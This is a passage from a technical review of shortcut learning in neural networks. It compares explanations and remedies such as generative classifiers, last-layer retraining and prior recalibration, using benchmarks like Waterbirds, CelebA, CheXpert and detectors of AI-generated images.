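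The study calls this memorisation, but a model that reproduced the skewed data perfectly would also make every 1 green. The diffusion results are therefore weak evidence about which cues are easy. A further experiment on the GANs is more informative. A GAN's fake-detecting network is itself a classifier, and after training on the skewed data it treated real green 1s differently from real red ones. Adding the penalty from *Gradient Starvation* for the first 80 of 200 passes reduced this difference, and in some cases the generator then applied the rare feature to other digits. The data had not changed, so the training method must have contributed to the original result.

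### What diffusion models learn first

Diffusion models also learn some features sooner than others. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, predict the order from what they call the concept signal, |∂G/∂z|, which measures how much the image changes when a feature does. Here z is the value of the feature, such as size, and G is the process that draws the image. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles and then asked for small blue ones. The models learned colour in fewer steps when the contrast between red and blue was stronger, and learned size in fewer steps when the difference in size was larger.

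The stronger feature also determined the early mistakes. If colour had the stronger signal, the model first drew large blue circles, with the right colour and the wrong size. If size had the stronger signal, it first drew small red ones. With more training it learned to draw small blue circles in both cases. An easy cue can therefore delay the harder one without blocking it, at least in these simple images, and stopping training early can make a temporary preference look permanent. (Video models also seem to put colour first.)

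Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, derive an order of learning for a simplified diffusion model. Any image can be broken down into a sum of fixed patterns, such as the broad outline of a face or the texture of its skin. Suppose that the strength of one pattern varies across the training images with variance λ, and that the added noise has variance σ². A linear denoiser multiplies the pattern by a weight w, and its average squared error is:

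(1 − w)² · λ + w² · σ²

The first term is the part of the pattern that the denoiser wrongly removes, and the second is the noise that it lets through. The best weight is λ/(λ + σ²). With learning rate η, the distance from this best weight shrinks over training time t in proportion to:

exp(−2η(λ + σ²)t)

Patterns with more variance therefore converge faster. Wang and Pehlevan then follow the effect through all the steps of generation. The time τ that a pattern needs to reach its proper strength in the generated images is approximately:

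τ ∝ 1/λ

A pattern with a tenth of the variance of another takes about ten times as long to learn. Coarse outlines usually have high variance and fine details low variance, which could explain why diffusion models get letter strokes and finger joints wrong if training stops early.

The prediction held well for fully connected networks trained on artificial data. On small photographs of faces, the order was the same but the differences in timing were smaller, and a pattern with a tenth of the variance took two to three times as long to learn. In convolutional U-Nets, the usual architecture for image diffusion, the order essentially vanished. Wang and Pehlevan attribute this to the networks' width and to their small filters, which make them learn many patterns together. The formula therefore poorly predicts the order in which many practical image generators learn.

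A different order does appear in U-Nets. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) compares pairwise statistics, meaning the average brightness of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels, with relations that involve more pixels at once. The researchers trained a U-Net on small greyscale photographs, then tested it on real photographs and on imitations that matched them only in their pairwise statistics. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the U-Net removed noise equally well from both. It did better on the real photographs only later, so it had begun by using pairwise statistics alone.

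Their theory gives the number of training examples, n, that a very simple denoiser needs in order to find a pattern in inputs with d values:

n ≈ dᵏ⁻¹

The number of training examples needed to learn a pattern grows as a power of the number of input values. The exponent depends on k, the lowest order of statistic that reveals the pattern and that the network can use. A pattern visible in pairwise correlations has k = 2, and one visible only in fourth-order statistics has k = 4. With 100 input values, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the pairwise pattern takes about 100 examples to learn and the fourth-order pattern about a million.

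The gap can close if the two patterns are correlated. The denoiser may then learn both from roughly d examples, because the easy pattern helps it learn the hard one. Gradient starvation has the opposite effect: an easy feature hinders the learning of a harder one correlated with it. The proof covers a network with a single hidden unit, so it does not show which effect is stronger in a large generator.

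### Measuring ease in advance

The view explains nothing if the only evidence that a cue is easy is that networks learn it. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard definition of easy and difficult features. For the bird photographs, Hermann and colleagues partly reason backwards from the network's behavior. They find that the background influences the network more than its predictivity justifies, and conclude that the background must be more available.

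Their other experiments avoid the problem because they set the amplification of a feature or the size of an object before training. The concept signal and the variance of a pattern also come from the data, not the trained model. For ordinary images, Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work that measured how well a simple linear classifier could read each feature from an untrained network. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network usually favoured the one that had been easier to read before training. Description length could also serve as a measure of ease, since a shortcut is often the more compact rule.

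*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises a rival explanation. Networks may favour patterns that occur often in their data, and the common patterns in nature may happen to be simple. Frequency cannot explain the results with artificial features, because every example contained both features. It is harder to rule out for natural images, where simple patterns are also common.

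None of these measures works for every network. Location, the easy cue for stars and moons, is unavailable to a convolutional network. Variance predicts the order of learning in fully connected diffusion models but not in convolutional ones. Availability therefore depends on the network as well as the data. Reading features from an untrained network accounts for both, but the evidence Hermann and colleagues cite for it comes from classifiers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models sometimes learn a shortcut even when the spurious feature is no easier to learn than the core feature.

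## The view that learning to generate protects against shortcuts

Once a classifier trained with cross-entropy can use a shortcut to predict the label of a training example, it gets little further training signal from that example. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) proposes using generative classifiers, which learn p(x | y), the probability of an input x given a label y, instead of p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input, which ordinary (discriminative) classifiers learn. A discriminative classifier may be able to guess a bird's label from the water behind it, but a generative classifier has to model the whole photograph, including the bird.

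Bayes' rule turns such a model into a classifier, because p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y), where p(y) is how common the label y is. Once the model has learned both features, it should weight each one by how consistently that feature goes with the label. Li and colleagues expect this to favour core features.

### How to classify with a generator

For images, Li and colleagues train a diffusion model that takes the label as an extra input, using the default settings for image generation. The model does not give p(x | y) directly, but its denoising error can stand in for it. Classifying an image x then takes four steps:

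1. Draw random noise ε and a step t, and mix the noise into the image to get xₜ, as in training.
2. Run the model on xₜ once with each candidate label y, and record the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖².
3. Repeat with fresh noise and average the errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The steps rest on this approximation, which leaves out constants that are the same for every label:

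log p(x | y) ≈ − average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²

(The paper prints it without the minus sign, although its procedure correctly picks the lowest error.) If the image is a zero on a green background and the model is given the label 1, it predicts a vertical stroke on green, so it removes noise well from the background and badly from the digit. Given the label 0, it does the reverse. The predicted label depends on which error is larger.

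For text, Li and colleagues train an autoregressive model with a marker for the label at the start of each passage. The log-probability of a passage is then a sum over its words or word fragments:

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | y, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The model reads the passage once with each label and chooses the label that makes the text most probable.

A generative model can classify images well without generating good ones, because it only has to assign an image a higher probability under the right label than under the others. On photographs of celebrities, the diffusion model classified 90% of images correctly even though the pictures it generated still had obvious flaws. The main drawback is the amount of computation. With two labels and 100 noise samples for each, classifying a single image takes 200 runs of a large network, which Li and colleagues call impractical.

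### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues used five standard benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the model must tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in CelebA it must identify celebrities with blond hair. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue from three hospitals, with images from a fourth for the out-of-distribution test. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test uses images from a different period and the region where the model does worst. CivilComments contains online comments, and the model must recognise toxic ones regardless of which demographic group they mention.

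The comparison included standard training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts without labels for the spurious feature. Two of these methods focus on examples that are hard for a first network, and the third samples every class equally often. The "harder test" in the table is worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon, where it is accuracy at the new hospital.

| Benchmark | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Harder test: standard | Harder test: best other baseline | Harder test: generative |
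|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best in all five harder tests, but by very different margins. On CelebA, it beat equal sampling of the classes by only half a point. On CivilComments, it scored 8.1 points higher than standard training for the worst group but 10.8 points lower in the ordinary test.

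Li and colleagues also compared generative and discriminative classifiers that had the same accuracy on the ordinary test. The generative ones did better on the harder test for CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly Camelyon. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds showed the same relationship between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on the harder one. The largest gain in the table therefore comes from a benchmark where the generative classifier was better at the task overall.

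### What stronger baselines reach

All the classifiers in this comparison were trained from scratch and without group labels, which identify each example's spurious feature. That is fair in one sense, but it leaves the baselines far below their usual level. On Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% worst-group accuracy for standard training and 79.1% for the method from *Learning from Failure*. Li and colleagues report 32.2% and 28.9% for the same two methods. The most likely reason for the gap is that most work on Waterbirds starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

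Other methods score higher. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports 80.8% without group labels and 85.8% with them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 92.9% after retraining the last layer of a fine-tuned network. It also warns against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning, because much of the score can come from pretraining.

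The generative classifier also used some pretraining, because its diffusion model worked on images compressed by an encoder already trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that encoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds but rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon. The pretrained encoder therefore accounts for more than a third of the gain on Waterbirds and none of it on Camelyon, which makes the Camelyon result more convincing.

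On CelebA, Li and colleagues found that a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet did better than one trained from scratch, but worse in the harder test than generative classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy. On CivilComments, pretrained discriminative models overtake the generative classifier after last-layer retraining. *UNMASK* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 61.4% for the generative classifier. The language models BERT and RoBERTa reached 59.0% and 55.7% with standard training, and about 71% and 72% after retraining.

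Comparisons by other researchers are mixed. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine datasets. Among the largest models, autoregressive generative classifiers beat discriminative ones when examples were scarce, but fell behind on the full datasets. They were also more sensitive to damaged text. The discriminative model's score fell by 10% when 51.1% of the words and word fragments were randomly deleted, compared with 37.8% for the autoregressive model and 54.4% for a text diffusion model. Kasa and colleagues did not test distribution shift, so their results limit the claim but do not contradict it. In *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero et al. (2025) found diffusion classifiers competitive with the best discriminative ones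 on chest X-ray and skin cancer images.

The case for a generative classifier is therefore best where nobody can label the shortcut and no suitable pretrained network exists.

### Why the label has to come first

Li and colleagues tested whether the training signal lasts longer in generative models by measuring the size of each example's gradient during training on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradients soon vanished for examples that followed the spurious correlation and faded later for the exceptions. In the generative model, the gradients were about equally large for both groups throughout training and grew slightly.

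Li and colleagues narrowed down the cause in another experiment by training the same autoregressive network in three ways. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when trained only to predict the label from the text, 35.4% when trained to predict the text and then the label, and 61.4% when trained to predict the label and then the text.

The second network also had to model every word, yet it did no better than the first, so modelling the whole input is not enough to prevent shortcuts. A network that predicts the label after the text can model the text thoroughly and still predict the label from the easiest feature. Putting the label first makes the prediction of each word depend on the label, so every word tests what the network has learned about that label.

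### When each approach wins

Li and colleagues studied an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1, to see when generative classifiers do better. The core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature has size B, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. About a thousand other inputs are pure noise.

The discriminative method is logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. The generative method is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class and assumes that both clouds have the same spread. With plenty of data, and features that are independent within each class, it gives each feature this weight:

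weight = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

The core feature's weight is 2/σ². The spurious feature averages 0.8B in one class and −0.8B in the other, with a variance of 0.36B² within each, so its weight is 1.6B / 0.36B², or 4.44/B. Multiplying this weight by the feature's size, B, cancels the B, so the feature contributes 4.44 or −4.44 however large it is. Making the shortcut larger therefore does not increase its influence. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, amplifying the shortcut was enough to make discriminative networks rely on it.

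How much the spurious feature matters then depends on σ. At σ = 0.15 the core feature contributes about 89 on average, so the spurious feature's 4.44 hardly matters. At σ = 0.6 the core feature contributes only about 5.6. When the spurious feature points to the wrong class, the core feature has to exceed 0.8 to outweigh it, which happens 63% of the time. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 95% of the time.

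The experiments followed the same pattern. At σ = 0.15, the generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature with as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

The results also depend on the size of the noise inputs. When the noise inputs are large, logistic regression uses them to memorise the training examples, and the generative method does better both in and out of distribution. When they are small, logistic regression does better in both settings. At intermediate sizes, logistic regression does better in distribution and the generative method does better out of distribution, which is also the pattern on CelebA and CivilComments.

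### A limit that comes from the data

Even a perfect generative classifier can follow a shortcut. In the coloured-digits example, the background colour matches the digit 95% of the time. If the cues are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, Bayes' rule sums the cues' log-odds. A cue that is right with probability q contributes ln(q / (1 − q)), so colour contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

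If shape identifies the digit 99% of the time, it contributes 4.60 to the log-odds. For a zero on green, this outweighs the 2.94 that colour contributes towards 1, so the probability of 0 is 84% and the classifier gets the exception right. If sloppy handwriting makes shape only 90% reliable, shape contributes 2.20 and the probability of 0 drops to 32%, so the classifier follows colour whenever the two cues disagree.

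Several weak shortcuts can also combine to outweigh a more reliable cue. Two independent shortcuts that are each right 95% of the time together contribute 5.89 to the log-odds, compared with 4.60 for a shape cue that is right 99% of the time.

An ideal generative classifier and an ideal discriminative classifier would give the same answers, because both would make the best possible predictions for the training distribution. Learning to generate can therefore correct a network's tendency to rely on easy cues, but it cannot help when the spurious feature is the better predictor in the training data.

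### Generative models that learned the shortcut

Three years before Li and colleagues, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Chroma-VAE* that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning. They used coloured digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of them. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. A standard classifier scored 17.8% on the test, a variational autoencoder trained together with a classifier scored 13.2%, and a classifier trained on the codes of an already trained autoencoder scored 11.4%.

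This is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues' view than it seems. As in the coloured-digit test of *Gradient Starvation*, the wrong labels made colour a better predictor than shape (2.20 in log-odds against 1.10), so even an ideal classifier would have followed colour. Both autoencoders also modelled the image first and then predicted the label from the result, which is the order that failed on CivilComments.

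A second experiment, by Yang and colleagues, is stronger evidence against this view. They added a small blue patch to 90% of the images of blond people in CelebA and to no other images, then trained a true generative classifier, which models the image given the label. When they moved the patch to the images of people who were not blond, the classifier's accuracy was 3.95%.

Some of these errors were unavoidable, since every training image with the patch showed a blond person. But one in ten blond people had no patch, and their hair could still have identified them. If blond people made up about 15% of the test images, as they do in CelebA, the model got at least 73% of those people wrong. This may be because it was built on an autoencoder, a much weaker image model than a diffusion model.

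Yang and colleagues also used the shortcut's simplicity to expose it. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the internal features of a discriminative classifier. The decoder reproduced the blue patch sharply but gave many of the people with a patch nearly the same face. The classifier had kept the patch and discarded most of the rest of the image because the patch takes little information to store and predicts the label well.

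Yang and colleagues' method, Chroma-VAE, divides an autoencoder's code into two parts. Both parts feed the decoder, but only the first feeds a classifier. The shortcut collects in the first part because it is the most compact information that predicts the label, while the second part holds most of the information the decoder uses to reconstruct the image. They then discard the first classifier and train a new one on the second part alone.

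On the coloured digits, the new classifier scored 72.4%, close to the maximum of 75% for a classifier that uses only shape. On CelebA, with every exception to the correlation removed from the training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 29.4% to 54.4%. On chest X-rays from two collections with very different pneumonia rates, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute that fall to how poorly the autoencoder models X-rays.

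Chroma-VAE can succeed where colour is the better predictor because it assumes, without evidence from the data, that the compact cue is the spurious one. If the core feature were more compact, the method would discard it. Yang and colleagues note that many spurious features are not compact, such as the whole backgrounds in Waterbirds.

In *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) trained autoencoders on digits in which each shape had a fixed colour, then had the models redraw digits in new colours. The models often used the shape's training colour instead. They had learned both features, as the generative objective requires, but had not stored them separately.

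When shape and colour are perfectly correlated, nothing in the images shows that they can vary independently. Here too, the remedy was information from outside the biased data. Shao and colleagues used only 600 extra images, compared with 60,000 in the training set. Some of these extra images were labelled, and in all of them one feature stayed fixed while the other varied. The model could then draw digits in colours it had never seen them in.

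### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on, which undermines an older hope that low probability could at least be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a model that turns images into noise through reversible steps and can therefore calculate their likelihood exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs required 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training set, required only 2.389.

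Autoencoders and an autoregressive model showed the same error, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the averages and variances of the pixel values in the two collections. Roughly speaking, house numbers vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the model's distribution. Later work, summarised in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026), identified complexity as the main factor. Likelihood depends mostly on how predictable neighbouring pixels are, and much less on what the image shows.

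*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign such high likelihood to images of house numbers yet never generate one. The explanation distinguishes density from probability. Likelihood is a density, whereas the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume.

A model could put 99.9% of its probability on a flat sheet and 0.1% on a thread as long as the sheet is wide, with both 10,000 times thinner than that width. The density in the middle of the thread would then be about ten times that of the sheet, yet only one sample in a thousand would come from the thread. Simple images are like the thread because they can vary in fewer directions. Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an image as familiar only if it has a high likelihood and the model also allows variation in many directions around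 it.

More recent work suggests that generative models assign higher likelihoods to simple images because of an inductive bias in the models, not because of their training data. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several kinds of model. A diffusion model's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with a ranking by how well the images compress. An autoregressive model trained on a single complex photograph still assigned higher likelihoods to simple images, and its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.94 with that of the fully trained model. A generative objective therefore does not remove the bias toward simplicity.

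*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) offers a partial correction. The method disturbs each image before calculating its likelihood, and it disturbs images more if they are less similar to a stored set of familiar images. This restores the expected order, in which familiar images have higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, without retraining the model. The method works even if the model receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, so much of the information about what is familiar must come from the stored set.

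A generative classifier compares the same image under different labels, so a preference for simple images cancels out if it is equal under each label. The margin for error is small, however. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,600 bits to encode, at 3.464 bits for each of its 3,072 pixel values, while a cue that is right 99% of the time contributes fewer than seven bits to the comparison. If the model's errors differ between two labels by more than that, they can outweigh the cue.

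## The view that the last step is fitted to the wrong population

On CivilComments, ordinary classifiers overtook the generative one after researchers retrained only their last layers. Such a small change could hardly have helped unless the earlier layers had already learned what makes a comment toxic. According to the fourth view, a biased network often contains the core feature, and its mistakes come from a final step tuned to the frequencies in the training data.

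### Core features in biased networks

The best evidence comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on several versions of Waterbirds. In the most biased version, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on test images that mixed birds and backgrounds, but scored 94% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The biased network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as the one trained on grey, but the background had more influence on its predictions than the birds did.

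Pretraining may have supplied much of that knowledge, since ImageNet contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half, the spurious feature, showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, the core feature, was harder to learn and showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% in the worst group. Yet a linear classifier fitted to their internal features on balanced data could accurately identify the digits and clothes in the bottom half. It could do so for cars and trucks only if the top half had not matched the label in some of the training images, though 1% was enough.

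These results limit what gradient starvation can explain, because a shortcut can stop the core feature from influencing the answer even when the earlier layers still represent it.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. Last-layer retraining replaces only those weights:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data as usual.
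2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Collect a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to that set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the three benchmarks already described and on MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of words such as "never".

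| Benchmark | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Average: before | Average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average weights each group by how common it is in training, so it falls when the network stops using a shortcut that works on the training data. The worst-group results are close to those of the best compared method that needs group labels for the entire training set.

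Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both the training set and the held-out set, from one minority example for every 20 majority examples up to equal numbers. Retraining the last layer on the held-out set clearly beat standard training only when that set was more balanced than the training set. The retrained network also had about the same worst-group accuracy as a network trained entirely on data with the held-out set's balance. This is good support for the fourth view, because the last layer took on the group frequencies of the data it was fitted to. Some researchers had reported that retraining helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set, which would be odd if the fault lay in the frequencies. Hill and colleagues trace those earlier successes to methods that had balanced the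 groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong.

Retraining the last layer gave more mixed results on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023). The images were photographs of skin lesions, and 46% of the benign training cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion until a patch appeared, and then to the patch. A new last layer can change the weight of such a mixed feature but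 can't split it in two. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

### Correcting for the training rates

An even smaller repair keeps every weight and adjusts only the score that comes out. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the standard formula, known as prior correction. It assumes label shift, in which only the frequencies of the answers change. Bayes' rule splits the odds that a case x is positive into two factors:

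odds(positive | x) = [p(x | positive) / p(x | negative)] · [p(positive) / p(negative)]

The first factor is the evidence in the image, which by assumption stays the same. The second is the odds before anyone looks at the image. To move a score to a new population, one divides by the old value of the second factor and multiplies by the new one. In logarithms:

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − training log-odds + target log-odds

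Suppose that 90% of the training cases in some group were positive, and the model gives a new case from that group a score of 0.80. The score's odds are 0.80/0.20, or 4, and the training odds are 0.90/0.10, or 9. If the target rate is 50%, the target odds are 1, so the corrected odds are 4/9 and the corrected score is 0.31. The original score was below the group's training rate of 0.90, so the image itself was evidence against the disease.

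In another group, where only 10% of training cases were positive, a score of 0.20 has odds of 1/4. Dividing by the training odds of 1/9 gives 9/4, or a score of 0.69. The two patients have changed places. Within a group the order never changes, because every case moves by the same amount. (The same ratios can also adjust how often a generator produces each kind of output.)

People often don't know the target rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases. They correct the scores using the training rate as a first guess, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They trained a network on artificial data with equally common classes and applied it where 10% of cases were positive. The procedure estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true rate would have raised it to 94.0%.

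Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, extend the method to shortcuts. Their network predicts the label and the spurious feature together, and they correct its predictions for how often each combination occurs in the target domain. The model can then still use the spurious feature, as a doctor would want to if a disease were more common in one group of the target population. On coloured digits and chest X-rays, the corrected models outperformed models designed to ignore the spurious feature, especially when the feature and the label were strongly correlated in the target domain, whether positively or negatively.

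### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Kina and Petersen (2026) make the strongest claim for this kind of repair in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They argue that shortcut learning is fundamentally a calibration problem, because standard training fits each group's scores to that group's disease rate in the training data.

Their test case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain. The main experiment used 2,307 training images from CheXpert, a public chest X-ray collection. About three quarters of the positive cases had a drain, compared with about a quarter of the negative cases. If the two classes were equally common, the odds of pneumothorax would be 3 to 1 given a drain alone and 1 to 3 given its absence. For a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain to rank above a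 patient with a drain and no collapse, the evidence from the lungs would have to favor pneumothorax more than nine times as strongly in the first patient as in the second.

Kina and Petersen calculated two AUCs. The aligned one compares positive cases that have a drain with negative cases that don't, and the misaligned one compares positive cases without a drain with negative cases that have one. Their fairness score is the harmonic mean of the two:

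fairness score = 2 / (1/aligned AUC + 1/misaligned AUC)

The fairness score is the harmonic mean of the aligned and misaligned AUCs, so it is low if either is low. A standard network had an aligned AUC of 0.995 and a misaligned AUC of 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and its fairness score was 0.37.

The researchers then recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains. They fitted a smooth curve to each group's validation scores, weighting the cases so that positives and negatives counted equally. Both AUCs and the fairness score were then 0.73. A score that depended only on the drain would have had an AUC of 0.5 on both sets after recalibration. Since the correction used only the score and the group, the network's output must have contained information about the lung.

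Last-layer retraining did worse, with a fairness score of 0.56 before recalibration and 0.62 after. Kina and Petersen take this as a sign that retraining is unnecessary. The comparison is uneven, though, because recalibration uses the drain status of every new patient and last-layer retraining doesn't. The results also come from a test set of only 100 images, although recalibrated standard training came first on a second collection too.

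The fairness score also does not measure how well the model finds a collapsed lung among patients who all have drains, because both of its AUCs compare patients across the two groups. Recalibration changes little or nothing among those patients. After recalibration, the aligned AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, a real loss at any hospital where drains and disease still occur together. Recalibration overcorrected two large pretrained networks. In one of them, MedSigLIP, the aligned AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.76 while the misaligned AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87.

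### Accidental cues in detectors of generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images are a second case, and one of their shortcuts comes from file formats. Researchers usually collect real photographs as JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and store generated images as PNG files, which don't. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found this difference in most common training sets for detectors. Image size is another cue. In GenImage, a large benchmark, each of the eight generators produces square images of one fixed size, while the real photographs vary in size.

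To find out whether detectors use compression as a cue, Grommelt and colleagues first compressed generated images. Standard detectors then classified many more of them as real. This could have been because compression also erases the traces a generator leaves, so they next tested real photographs that had never been compressed, which contain no such traces. A detector recognised 80.5% of these as real, 94.8% after light compression, and all of them after heavy compression. Image size also mattered. A detector trained on 128-pixel images from one generator made most of its mistakes on very small real photographs.

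Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on real and generated images with the same compression and similar sizes. The better data removed much of the problem in this case. Although fewer than a quarter of the training images remained, average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another.

### Adding one constant

Retraining a detector for every new generator is often impractical. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, start from a common pattern in which detectors tested on an unfamiliar generator mostly err by classifying generated images as real. They suggest that detectors learn the flaws of the generators they trained on and treat any image without those flaws as real. The new images therefore get lower scores, but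 these may still be higher than the scores of real photographs. Consistent with this, *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports that the best threshold for most detectors differs from one dataset to another.

The remedy is to add the same constant to every score, which amounts to moving the threshold. Yang and colleagues choose it in one of two ways:

- With about 100 labelled images from the target domain, they draw a smooth curve through the scores of the real images and another through those of the generated ones, then pick the threshold with the fewest expected errors.
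- Without labels, they use the average score as the threshold.

They justify using a single constant by assuming that new generated images are more or less likely than the old ones by a fixed factor. This can't be literally true of two distributions over the same images, because the probabilities in each must sum to 1, so the case for the method depends on its results.

Across nine detectors, the labelled version raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points on a benchmark with 16 generators, and by 4.9 to 16.2 points on GenImage. The unlabelled version raised it by 0.9 to 7.8 and 1.5 to 15.8 points respectively on the same benchmarks. The clearest example is RINE, a detector trained on images from Stable Diffusion. Its accuracy on images from another generator, GLIDE, was 53.2%, barely better than guessing, but rose to 97.3% with the labelled constant. Its scores had therefore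 already separated real and generated images almost perfectly.

The unlabelled version depends on the mix of images. If real images score around −4 and generated ones around 2, an equal mix averages −1, halfway between them. If nine images in ten are real, the average is −3.4, and the detector would flag many real photographs. Both benchmarks contain equal numbers of real and generated images, which is unlikely on a website.

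### Where recalibration fails

A single constant cannot improve how a detector ranks images. CNNSpot, another detector trained on Stable Diffusion images, scored 50.0% on images from the generator BigGAN, 49.1% with the labelled constant and 38.1% with the unlabelled one. Compression both misplaces the threshold and worsens the ranking. The detector AIDE averaged 92.8% accuracy on the original files of the 16-generator benchmark and 60.2% after JPEG compression. The constant raised this to 75.6%, and no choice of threshold is likely to recover much of the rest.

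Yang and colleagues also tried Chameleon, a collection of generated images that people had mistaken for photographs. The labelled constant raised the nine detectors' accuracy from 57–63% to 59–67%. Calling every image real would give an accuracy of about 57%. The scores each detector gave to real and generated images overlapped heavily.

Correcting each group separately can change how cases from different groups rank against each other, but it requires knowing the group of every new case. Kina and Petersen had to train a separate classifier to find the drains in CheXpert, and it reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. If the two groups' training rates are 75% and 25%, putting a patient in the wrong group changes the corrected odds ninefold. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out set, but it also requires someone to have identified the shortcut.

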